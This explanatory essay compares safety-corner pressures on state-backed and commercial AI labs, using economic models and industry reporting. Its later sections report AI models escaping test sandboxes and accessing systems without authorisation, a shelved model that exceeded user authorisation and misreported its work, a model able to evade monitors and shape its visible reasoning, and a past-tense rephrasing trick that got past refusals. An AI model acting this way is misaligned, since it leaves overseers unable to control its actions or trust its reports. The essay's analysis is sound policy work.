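# Do state-backed AI labs face more or less pressure to cut safety corners than commercial labs?

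## State-backed and commercial labs, and the two arguments about them

An AI lab is an organisation that trains large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Private companies run most of the leading labs and pay for them with sales and investors' money. Governments have recently begun to fund and direct AI labs too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of government-backed projects that aim to make a country less dependent on foreign AI. The index held one project in January 2023 and 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

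People disagree about how state backing affects safety. Some think a lab that does not have to earn money can test its models for longer and publish more about them. Others think national prestige and political deadlines also make labs race, and tempt them to skip tests just as commercial competition does.

### Who pays and who gives the orders

A state-backed lab is an AI developer that a government owns, mainly funds, or has chosen and subsidised to build a national model. A commercial lab relies on sales and private investment, even if some of its customers are governments.

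A state is most closely tied to an AI lab when it runs the lab itself. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders name Switzerland, Spain and Singapore as countries that already operate public AI labs. Saudi Arabia instead works through a company, HUMAIN, which is backed by its sovereign wealth fund. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes HUMAIN as covering everything from data centres to finished applications.

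Public money also goes to groups of universities and research centres. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) lists OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, as an example of public AI.

South Korea's science ministry has teams of private companies compete for state support and cuts some of them at each round. In August 2026 it kept three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, and dropped the startup Motif Technologies despite Motif's strong results on global benchmarks (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The remaining companies still have shareholders and products to sell, so their managers can feel commercial and political pressure at once.

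For other firms, the state is only a large customer. When Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted military access to its Claude models, OpenAI signed its own deployment deal with the US Department of War, according to Asplund's *$100B sovereign AI boom*. OpenAI is still a commercial lab under the definition above, but such a customer can make demands. Among the labs building the most capable models, Google is about as close to purely commercial as any. It pays for its models out of its other businesses, and no government directed it to build them.

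Some labs are hard to classify as state-backed or commercial. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* puts Chinese government investment in AI at over $140 billion, but that figure is for the whole country and does not show whether a particular firm, such as DeepSeek, counts as state-backed.

### What counts as cutting a safety corner

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Many also publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities they test for. Its core is a set of if-then commitments to add stated safeguards or hold a model back if it has a given ability. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Developers also commonly release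 a model with a system card, which reports the tests, risks and safeguards.

A lab cuts a safety corner when, to gain time or money, it shortens, skips or overrules a test, safeguard or disclosure that its own standards or staff called for. For example, a lab's framework might give outside testers six weeks with each new model, but a manager gives them one because a rival has just announced a launch. A company that promised a system card with every model might start selling a model in March and publish its card in May, leaving customers without an account of the risks for two months. Or testers might find that rephrasing a harmful request gets it past the model's refusals (Bengio and colleagues note that putting the request in the past tense has worked), and an executive might approve the release even though the framework requires such failures to be repaired first.

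Whether a team has cut a corner depends partly on its motive. A team that drops a test because the test no longer measures anything useful has not cut a corner, and neither has a team that runs a test badly through inexperience.

Because this definition holds labs to their own promises, a lab that has promised nothing, and whose staff ask for nothing, has no corners to cut. A strict lab that breaks one commitment in ten may well be safer. Any comparison based on counting breaches therefore has to account for how demanding each lab's original standards were, or the labs with the lowest standards will look better than they should.

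### Pressure, capacity and harm

Safety pressure is the net incentive for the people who decide on testing and release to cut safety corners. It is easy to confuse with a lab's capacity to do safety work or with the harm its models cause.

Capacity means skilled staff, computing power and money, and public labs often have some of these but lack others. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* describes publicly funded labs that own some of the world's most powerful supercomputers but lack risk capital and the skills to develop products. A thin system card from such a lab could mean that managers were in a hurry, or just that nobody there knew how to run the tests. *Airbus for AI* also lists high sensitivity to legal risk among these labs' problems, which gives them an incentive to be cautious. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo on a June 2026 workshop, finds that many national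 AI efforts more broadly lack clear funding and technical expertise.

Harm depends on pressure and capacity, but also on how capable the model is and who uses it. A lab can release an untested weak model without hurting anyone, because people could already do the same things with an older one. Bengio and colleagues point out that tests before release often fail to predict behaviour in real use, so a frontier model may do damage even after passing every test. A clean accident record is therefore poor evidence that a lab's managers were under little pressure.

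Public debate tends to conflate these arguments. In an online discussion thread, *Should we nationalize AI development?*, one respondent gives three safety objections to nationalisation: governments could spend far more than companies, nations could race each other more dangerously than firms do, and the US government is less concerned about extinction risks from AI, and has less expertise in them, than the leading companies. All three could be true even if a state lab's managers never waived a test, and only the racing objection is directly about pressure. The spending objection concerns how soon dangerous systems arrive, and the objection about the US government is partly about capacity.

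### The patience argument

The case for expecting less pressure in state-backed labs goes like this:

1. The lab lives on a public budget, so it has no revenue target and no investors waiting for a return.
2. Its managers lose no market share when someone else launches first, so they have no need to release early.
3. They can spend the time on longer tests, and on repairs when a test goes badly.
4. They have no trade secrets to guard, so they can publish their data, methods and failures, and outsiders can catch what the lab's own staff missed.

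Schneier and Sanders make a version of this argument. They say OpenAI and Anthropic both began as attempts to keep AI out of the hands of unrestrained companies, but market incentives then captured both. If the two firms fail financially, Schneier and Sanders want the US government to turn them into national laboratories under congressional oversight, with open models and no need to feed investor hype. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wants a large public research centre modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN. The think tank's *CERN for AI* argues that making frontier AI safe is an unsolved scientific problem, and that the EU cannot gamble on foreign, profit-driven companies to solve it.

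A firm that delays a model for extra testing risks losing customers to a less careful competitor, Bengio and colleagues write, and much of the harm from a bad release falls on third parties, so the firm's own costs understate the cost to society. A government has more reason to count those third parties, at least when they are its own citizens. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes this point when it compares private, national and allied projects to build advanced AI. The argument is weaker for harm to foreigners, which is as external to a national lab as harm to bystanders is to a company.

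Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI* (2025) develops the openness part of the argument, proposing AI systems that are transparent and accountable to the public. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, and the most capable models were the least transparent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). But publishing everything may not be safe. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, has proposed publicly funded labs that would keep secret much of their work on defences against dangerous AI, because attackers could otherwise design around those defences (Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*).

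The vulnerable step is the second. It assumes that revenue is the main reason anyone hurries.

### The deadline argument

People who expect as much pressure in state-backed labs, or more, start from politics:

1. A government promises its public a national model that will stand comparison with the world's best.
2. The promise acquires a date, because budgets, elections and funding reviews have dates.
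3. The work runs late and the date does not move. Managers save time where outsiders are least likely to notice, and a waived safety test is hard to see from outside.
4. Staff who object now appear to be obstructing a national project. They lose influence or learn to keep quiet, and the government that might have inspected the lab is the one that made the promise.

Examples of the argument's first steps are easy to find. South Korea's national AI model project, launched in June 2025, aims for at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading global models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). This target and date do not show that anyone has waived a test. The fullest evidence for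 the later steps comes from older state programmes in nuclear power and spaceflight.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers an extreme case in which Western countries merge their efforts to build AGI (AI that can do most of what people can) into one project. A merger would remove much of the rivalry between Western companies. But if its purpose was to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment could become politically harder, even with a bigger lead, and China might speed up in response. Forethought adds that fewer people outside the project would have the expertise to expose malpractice. It also gives a reason to favour commercial rivalry that the patience argument leaves out: competitors scrutinise each other's systems and sometimes publish safety research to look more responsible.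 Forethought's conclusions are tentative.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes a trade-off for countries much like the one firms face. Governments increasingly treat AI as strategically important, and may have to choose between advancing their own capabilities and adopting safety measures that slow them down, particularly if they believe other countries are not adopting similar ones. The report does not estimate whether countries or firms face the harsher trade-off.

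*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* ranks the two kinds of project and partly supports both arguments. It rates a national project above a private one on safety, which it defines as holding back a system until rigorous tests have shown it to be safe, but below a private one on avoiding harmful race dynamics. These rankings are one author's judgements, not measurements, and the paper acknowledges that the field has no consensus. They are also in tension, because if a national project is more prone to racing, and racing leads to shortcuts, the project could lose its advantage in testing.

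In a 2023 essay, Bengio accepts the premises of both sides. Investors' push for market share could lead a company to sacrifice some safety, and government money may also come with conditions, because governments could seek military, economic or political dominance. Bengio proposes a network of non-profit labs that get most of their money from several democratic governments but are independent of all of them, under rules against using AI for dominance. If that is right, the source of the money matters less than who sets the goal and the deadline. A state-backed lab fits the patience argument if it has a safety mission and no deadline, and the deadline argument if it is under orders to catch up.

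### What would count as evidence

If the patience argument is right, state-backed labs will give testers more time than commercial labs do for similar models, postpone releases when tests go badly, and have the system card ready on launch day. If the deadline argument is right, waivers will cluster before summits, elections and funding reviews, and safety staff will leave or change jobs after objecting. Decisions that go against an organization's immediate interests would be the most informative. A ministry missing its own announced date because of a failed test, or a company holding back a profitable model, is better evidence of low pressure than published principles are.

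Few such observations exist, because few state-backed labs have worked at the frontier. The *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry and one to academia, with OpenAI, Google and Alibaba at the top of the list. The industry figure includes LG AI Research, one of the firms South Korea subsidises, so it slightly overstates the purely commercial share. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) observe in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the most capable models come from a small number of firms in two countries.

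Infrastructure such as data centres accounted for 80 percent of the new national AI projects that CNAS tracked in the first half of 2026. Most of the model projects that disclose their starting point adapt a foreign model that anyone can download. About 40 percent of all model projects train from scratch, but CNAS finds that all of those models, including Switzerland's Apertus, are far behind the frontier. Their developers have rarely had to decide whether to release a model that might be dangerous.

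Discussions of AI sovereignty focus mostly on dependence on foreign suppliers and seldom on catastrophic risks, according to the Stanford FSI memo, so those involved may not have been looking for danger. Outsiders have rarely checked whether even the large companies follow their safety frameworks. Much of the case on either side therefore rests on indirect evidence from mathematical models of races, the history of other state technologies, and studies of how ownership affects accidents.

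## How revenue, investors and rivals press on safety in commercial labs

A commercial lab loses future revenue when it delays a launch for safety testing, because a model sells best while it is among the best available. By the time safety testers get the finished model, the company has already spent the money on chips, electricity and researchers and cannot get it back, so in principle that spending should not affect whether it launches this week or in two months.

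Investors add to the pressure to move quickly. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that the leading labs have multi-billion-dollar valuations, and people who buy shares at such prices are paying for growth that has not happened yet. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Customers can also switch to a rival that has just released something better. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more GPT-6 models later that month, and planned another for October. Gangwar calls this pace breakneck in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026).

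Moving a launch date is expensive once sales staff and partners have it. Suppose a lab plans ten weeks of training and six weeks of testing before a launch on 1 October, and the training runs four weeks late. The lab can't release a half-trained model, so it keeps the date by cutting testing to two weeks. This can happen without anyone at the lab deciding that safety matters less, because testing comes last and a shorter test leaves a product that looks the same to the customer.

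Safety work also uses chips that could serve paying customers. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring system needs roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors.

A lab loses sales if it delays a release by a month, but much of the harm from an unsafe release falls on other people. If a criminal uses the model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, and the lab loses nothing unless a court holds it liable or angry customers leave. The problem is worse for very large harms, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. Shareholders would lose no more in a disaster that cost society a hundred times the company's value than in an ordinary bankruptcy.

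### When would profit-seeking labs slow down?

Competing labs do not always race, because a disaster would also end their profits. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster could strike at any time and wipe out both firms' future profits.

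A simple case shows the trade-off. Let both firms start exactly at the threshold, and let the yearly risk above it be a constant λ. Profits grow at rate α with a firm's own progress and shrink at a lower rate β with its rival's, so if both race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both keep to the threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but the risk is zero. With a discount rate of *r*, the two futures are worth these multiples of current profit:

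- both race: 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ)
- both keep to the threshold: 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

The second is larger when λ is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β), that is, when the yearly risk exceeds the yearly growth the firms give up. If racing firms grow by 20 percent a year and safety research moves at half their speed, slowing down is more profitable only when racing carries a risk of more than 10 percent a year. Most people would want the firms to slow down at a much lower risk, but a disaster costs the firms in the model only their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms bore any of the wider losses.

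In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may keep racing even when both would gain by slowing down. At intermediate levels of risk, it is stable for both firms to race and also for both to hold back. The danger depends on the leading firm, so if two firms are tied and one falls back alone, it gives up profit without reducing the danger. Racing stops being stable only at high risk. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a lab that can hide its strongest models for a while can build a bigger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, replacing the firms with national labs would not remove the problem.

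Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three labs, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The racing labs take 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they instead follow a common rule on how much computing power goes into research, chosen to maximise their own joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent.

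Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the model is not evidence for either figure. Gan's main finding, that the contest for commercial leadership accounts for most of the extra risk, also warrants some caution. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research. Impatience and the fact that each lab bears only part of the danger it creates explain only a small part of that speed, and Gan sets the strength of the contest to explain the rest. But labs might also race because they think the danger is small, or because each trusts itself more than its rivals, and Gan's estimate of competition would include the effect of those motives too.

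Gan also finds that when a lab that wants to be careful slows to the coordinated pace, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on speed, because it provides for safety audits but lets each company go as fast as it likes. Both of these models include only profit-seeking labs, though other theorists have added a publicly funded lab.

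### Shorter tests and weaker promises

The best-known account of shortened testing is a 2025 Financial Times story. According to Swan's *Safety Versus Profits*, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the newspaper that the time allowed had shrunk. OpenAI had reportedly allowed six months to test GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, but gave some testers of o3, a 2025 model, less than a week. One o3 tester said the company wanted the model out faster because there was more demand for it, and called this reckless.

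METR, which evaluates models for dangerous abilities, had three weeks to test o3 and a smaller model. It tested an earlier version of o3 than the one OpenAI released, and warned that more thorough tests would probably reveal more. OpenAI replied that the two versions were "basically identical".

The drop from six months to a few days may be less serious than it sounds. It compares the whole testing window for one model with the shortest that anyone had for another, and a lab that automates its tests can run more of them in a week than it once could. Most of the sources were also anonymous. Still, the complaint came from people doing the testing, and a test that a lab's own testers consider too short is a fairly clear case of a cut corner.

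Around the same time, several companies released models without first publishing safety documents. Swan reports that Google published its document for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model went public, and that xAI had still published none for Grok 3. OpenAI skipped the usual document for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that the model was not cutting-edge.

The companies then began to change their safety promises. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic, which had been known as the most safety-focused of the large labs, revised its own policy in February 2026. It will now delay a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", according to the policy as quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails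 loosen as AI rivalries grows*. The promise to delay therefore lapses when a rival is close behind, which is when the temptation to hurry is greatest.

Such clauses have a reasonable case behind them. If a careless lab takes the place of a careful one that stops, the world may be no safer, and Gan's result on unilateral restraint supports that worry. But each lab judges for itself how close its rivals are, so a lab that wants to launch can usually find a rival close enough to invoke the clause.

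The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic did best with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The reviewers concluded that the top four had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached set danger limits. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors do.

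The index also covers who can stop a release. A lab might be said to have a "stop authority" if someone who isn't responsible for the launch schedule can halt a release. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leaders' power to overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release without the executives' agreement. It found no procedure at xAI that sets out how failing a threshold affects the decision to release.

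These grades have weaknesses. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models. Four companies, including all three that failed, did not answer the institute's survey, so some low marks may partly reflect missing answers. The index includes no government-run labs, so it can't show whether they do better.

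The finding about pledges is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones. Withdrawing a pledge lowers the standard outsiders can use to judge the company's later releases, though it does not by itself mean the company has cut corners on safety.

### What pushes the other way

Some of the pressure on a commercial lab favours caution. Businesses that buy AI have their own risks to manage, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* treats weak safety scores as something to raise with suppliers. But customers push hardest on the faults that affect them. A bank that wants an AI agent to handle its files cares a great deal about whether the agent stays within its instructions, and has much less reason to ask whether the same model could help somebody make a pathogen.

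Courts can make companies pay for some of the harm they cause to outsiders. Families have sued companies including OpenAI and Google over suicides that they say chatbots encouraged. But plaintiffs have to trace the harm to a particular product, and the threat of a lawsuit can also make a company reluctant to look for problems. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue that companies have economic and reputational reasons to play down the risks of products already in use. They found that only 4 percent of the safety and reliability papers from five large AI companies dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical use, misinformation or persuasion. But the figure for six universities was 6 percent, so commercial motives can't be the main explanation for the neglect.

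A lab can sometimes improve its reputation by refusing a demand. Axios reported that Claude went to the top of Apple's App Store chart in the days after Anthropic turned down the Pentagon's demands. Consumers probably wouldn't reward a decision they never hear about, such as two more weeks of testing.

Staff have more leverage than customers in some ways, because few other people can do their jobs. By August 2026 OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety or the company's mission. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused some of its work that month. The threat of leaving works best before people act on it, because once a lab's most cautious employees have gone, fewer people are left to object.

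Governments apply pressure as well. In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026), which gives officials something to check the company against. Politicians can also apply pressure faster than they can pass laws. TechSpot noted that OpenAI announced its August slowdown a little over a week after Senator Bernie Sanders warned AI companies to slow down or face action in the Senate.

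Rivals also scrutinise each other. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in a 2025 pilot exercise, and each had a strong incentive to find the other's mistakes. Felstead wants much more of this kind of cooperation, including agreements to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold, but warns that fear of competition law holds the companies back. An antitrust regulator could see an agreement between rivals to stop developing a product as a cartel restricting supply.

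### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and telling them what work it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) that the model did worse than its predecessor on both counts.

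This was OpenAI's second stop in two months. In July its models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind for longer. On 7 August it also slowed the release of the first GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI said the new security measures had caused great cost and delays to its research.

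These decisions are evidence that commercial labs sometimes stop. OpenAI had close competitors and a share sale to prepare for, but it still gave up a planned launch after a failed test. Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to other systems during testing that summer, but Anthropic said its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to pause. The two companies made opposite decisions in much the same market, so commercial pressure leaves some room for judgement.

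The September decision to cancel GPT-6.1 probably didn't cost OpenAI much. GPT-6.1 was an update to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only weeks before, so its customers already had a new model. Cancelling an update is much easier than holding back a flagship for half a year while a rival takes the market.

An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did is both dangerous and a bad product. Business customers would have noticed eventually, and some would have left. Safety and sales didn't conflict in this case, so we can't infer from it what OpenAI would do if they did.

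Commercial labs can stop or slow down before the public sees a failure. OpenAI's own tests caught the problem with GPT-6.1 before any customer had used the model and before the press knew about it. In August the company slowed down over a danger that it couldn't rule out. OpenAI didn't wait for a public scandal in either case, although it made both decisions soon after an earlier one.

The first GPT-6 Astra is a harder case. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the August slowdown ended with the model's release on 3 September, first to selected organisations, and that OpenAI kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI acknowledged the model had more control over what appears in its written reasoning and could sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI's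 tests also indicated that it respected safety restrictions more often than an earlier model, so the release was defensible. But OpenAI released it even though it had become harder to monitor, while shelving the model that visibly broke its instructions. A commercial lab seems able to stop when its tests return a clear failure, but there is much less evidence that it will stop because its tests have become less reliable, which ordinary customers could not notice.

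### Shielding a lab from its investors

In an ordinary listed company, shareholders elect the board, and the board can replace a chief executive who keeps missing growth targets. Anthropic has tried to prevent its shareholders from having this power over its chief executive.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of Anthropic's board, and its trustees may not directly hold shares in the company. Founders can also keep control. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes through a special class of shares, so the other shareholders can't remove him as chief executive.

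If Anthropic's managers want to hold a model back for six months, angry shareholders can't elect a new board majority to replace them, but investors can still sell their shares or decline to buy more. A falling share price makes it more expensive to raise money for the next training run and reduces the pay of employees who hold stock. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, but the shares they've promised to charity are still worth more if the company grows.

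The arrangement doesn't reduce pressure from rivals, because customers can switch to a newer model under any voting structure. Anthropic was still a private company when it weakened its pause pledge in February 2026, and the condition it added was about its lead over competitors.

Freedom from shareholders doesn't make a lab careful either. It protects a founder who wants to hurry as well as one who wants to wait, and outside investors who thought the lab was being reckless would have little power to slow it down. Meta's founder is about as safe from shareholders as anyone in the industry, yet the company got only a D+ from the Future of Life Institute's reviewers. Anthropic's trust is more unusual, because its members have no direct stake in the share price and can change who sits on the board. They could use that power to back a delay, but choosing directors is a slow way to stop an imminent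 launch.

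## What changes when a lab does not need revenue

A publicly funded lab has no shareholders to persuade when it wants to delay a launch, but it does have to persuade whoever approves its budget. Economists studied this tradeoff long before anyone applied it to AI, mostly in prisons, schools and state factories. Their results give some support both to the argument that public funding lets a lab be patient and to the argument that it brings deadlines of its own.

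### Who gains from a skipped test

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) examines when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor. Its main example is prisons. A contract can fix the number of cells and meals, but the government can't foresee everything that makes a prison safe or dangerous. Whoever owns the prison decides what the contract leaves out.

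A manager in their model can work on cutting costs, which also lowers quality, and on improving quality. A private prison owner who saves money by hiring less experienced guards keeps the whole saving, while the public puts up with the worse prison. A public manager needs the government's permission for the same change, and the government considers the damage as well as the saving.

Suppose that *x* units of effort save *c*(*x*) in costs and do *b*(*x*) of damage to quality, and that each unit of effort costs the manager 1. The three cases then come out as follows, where a dash marks the gain from one more unit of effort:

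- best for society: *c*′(*x*) − *b*′(*x*) = 1
- private owner: *c*′(*x*) = 1
- public manager: (λ/2) × (*c*′(*x*) − *b*′(*x*)) = 1

The private owner ignores the damage that cost cuts do, and so cuts too much. The public manager takes that damage into account but gets at most half of the net gain, and so makes too few savings, even harmless ones. A manager who is easy to replace has little bargaining power and little reason to try anything new.

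An AI lab's safety framework has gaps like those in a prison contract. It might require testing whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, without specifying how many days the testers get or how hard they must try. Suppose a lab can save $10 million by ending such a test early, at an expected cost to the public of $15 million. A private owner would keep the $10 million. The director of a public lab would have to ask the ministry for permission, and a ministry that cared about the public would refuse. Hart and colleagues assume that cuts never do more damage than they save, although they say the opposite case is easy to analyse. Cuts that do more damage than they save are the important case for dangerous AI, and in that case the argument favours public ownership.

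In this model, public ownership does worse at improving quality. A public lab rarely skips tests, but it also rarely develops better ones. Suppose a new safeguard would be worth $20 million to the public after costs, but developing it would take $7 million worth of a manager's effort. A private contractor could bargain with the government for half the value, $10 million, and would go ahead. A public manager with a λ of 0.5 would get only $5 million, less than the effort is worth, so they would not develop it.

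This advantage of private ownership is probably smaller for AI than for prisons. In Hart and colleagues' model, the contractor sells to a government, which will pay for anything that benefits the public. Commercial AI labs sell mostly to businesses and consumers, who won't pay much for a safeguard that protects strangers. Hart and colleagues also find that competition solves the quality problem if customers can judge quality for themselves, but few customers could tell whether a lab had properly tested if its AI would help someone make weapons.

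The effect of public money depends on who owns the lab, and a government that funds a lab doesn't always own it. The companies that South Korea subsidises, for example, still belong to private shareholders. Under this theory they are contractors, which have reason to save money on whatever the funding agreement leaves out. The patience argument applies better to a lab that a government runs itself.

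The result also assumes that the government wants what the public wants. Hart and colleagues drop this assumption and find that corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a private buyer will pay a larger bribe, while politicians who want to reward supporters with jobs keep too much in public hands. A minister who wants a launch before an election poses a different problem. The director of the public lab still needs the minister's permission to shorten a test, but the minister now wants it shortened too.

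### Losses that the state covers

Around 1980 the Hungarian economist János Kornai described what he called the soft budget constraint. State firms in socialist economies often lost money but rarely closed, because governments rescued them with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. Managers learned to expect a rescue, which changed how they ran their firms long before any crisis.

Suppose a commercial lab and a state lab each find a serious fault in a new model. The repair will take six months, and each lab has enough cash for four. The commercial lab has to launch the faulty model or ask investors for more money while admitting that its product is late. The state lab asks its ministry for another two months' budget and expects to get it, so it can finish the repair before launching.

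The same expectation gives the lab less reason to be careful. If a state lab's model leaks people's medical records, the government may pay the compensation and still fund the lab the next year. Its managers could lose their jobs, but they don't have to fear that the lab will close. Kornai's theory predicts that state organisations will run late and over budget, but not that they will spend the extra time on safety.

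A rescue also depends on goodwill, since nobody is obliged to give the lab its extra two months. A director who may need them therefore has a good reason not to embarrass the minister. A lab that doesn't have to please customers may still have to please a much smaller group of people, and an impressive launch may satisfy them more easily than a long list of faults.

Some state-backed labs have hard budgets. South Korea drops a team from its national programme at each round, however badly the team needs the money. Some commercial labs may have soft budgets, if their managers believe that a government would not let them fail. Schneier and Sanders propose nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic after a financial collapse. Their proposal could soften both companies' budgets today if managers thought they would keep their jobs afterwards.

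### What the funder can measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) studied workers with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. As Hart and colleagues summarise the result, a strong reward for one objective, such as profit, can lead a worker to neglect others, such as quality. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores gets more practice tests and fewer experiments or discussions. It might do better to pay a flat salary, even though the scores measure something it wants.

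A ministry can easily check a lab's benchmark rank and whether it launched a model on time, but it will have much more trouble finding out whether testers spent a week trying to get round the model's safeguards or just ran an old script. Suppose a lab has 50 engineer-weeks left before a funding review, and each week spent on the benchmark raises its chance of surviving the review by one percentage point, while safety testing doesn't raise it at all. A conscientious director will still order some tests, but spending ten engineer-weeks on them instead of the benchmark lowers that chance by ten points.

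South Korea's target of 95 percent of the leading models' performance rewards capability, though the ministry may sincerely want safe models as well. Adding a safety target would help only if the lab couldn't meet it with little effort. Counting completed tests, for instance, would encourage the lab to run many easy ones.

Commercial labs have the same difficulty with sales, which are easy to measure. Holmström and Milgrom's result therefore favours public funding through a flat budget for several years that doesn't depend on rank or launch dates. A state lab whose funding depends each year on its leaderboard rank has lost most of the advantage of not needing revenue.

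### How much a lab minds losing

A publicly owned lab can still have rivals. Hart and colleagues point out that government-owned firms can compete with one another, and that a private firm may have no competitors. A model in which nobody earns revenue helps isolate the effect of rivalry.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

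A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. An enmity of 0 means the team doesn't care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A simpler race with invented numbers shows how enmity works. A lab wins with a chance of 0.4 if it keeps full safety, or 0.6 if it cuts its safety to 0.8. The rival's safety is 0.8 in both cases. The lab can expect:

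- with full safety: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.8 × (1 − *e*) = 0.4 + 0.48(1 − *e*)
- if it cuts: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.8 × (1 − *e*) = 0.48 + 0.32(1 − *e*)

| Enmity | Value of full safety | Value of cutting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The lab cuts safety corners only if *e* is above 0.5. Cutting raises the chance of a disaster from 12 to 20 percent in every row, so the danger is the same whether the lab is friendly or hostile. The hostile lab accepts the added danger because it dislikes the alternative more. The threshold is lower for a lab that starts behind, and labs with a mandate to catch up usually do.

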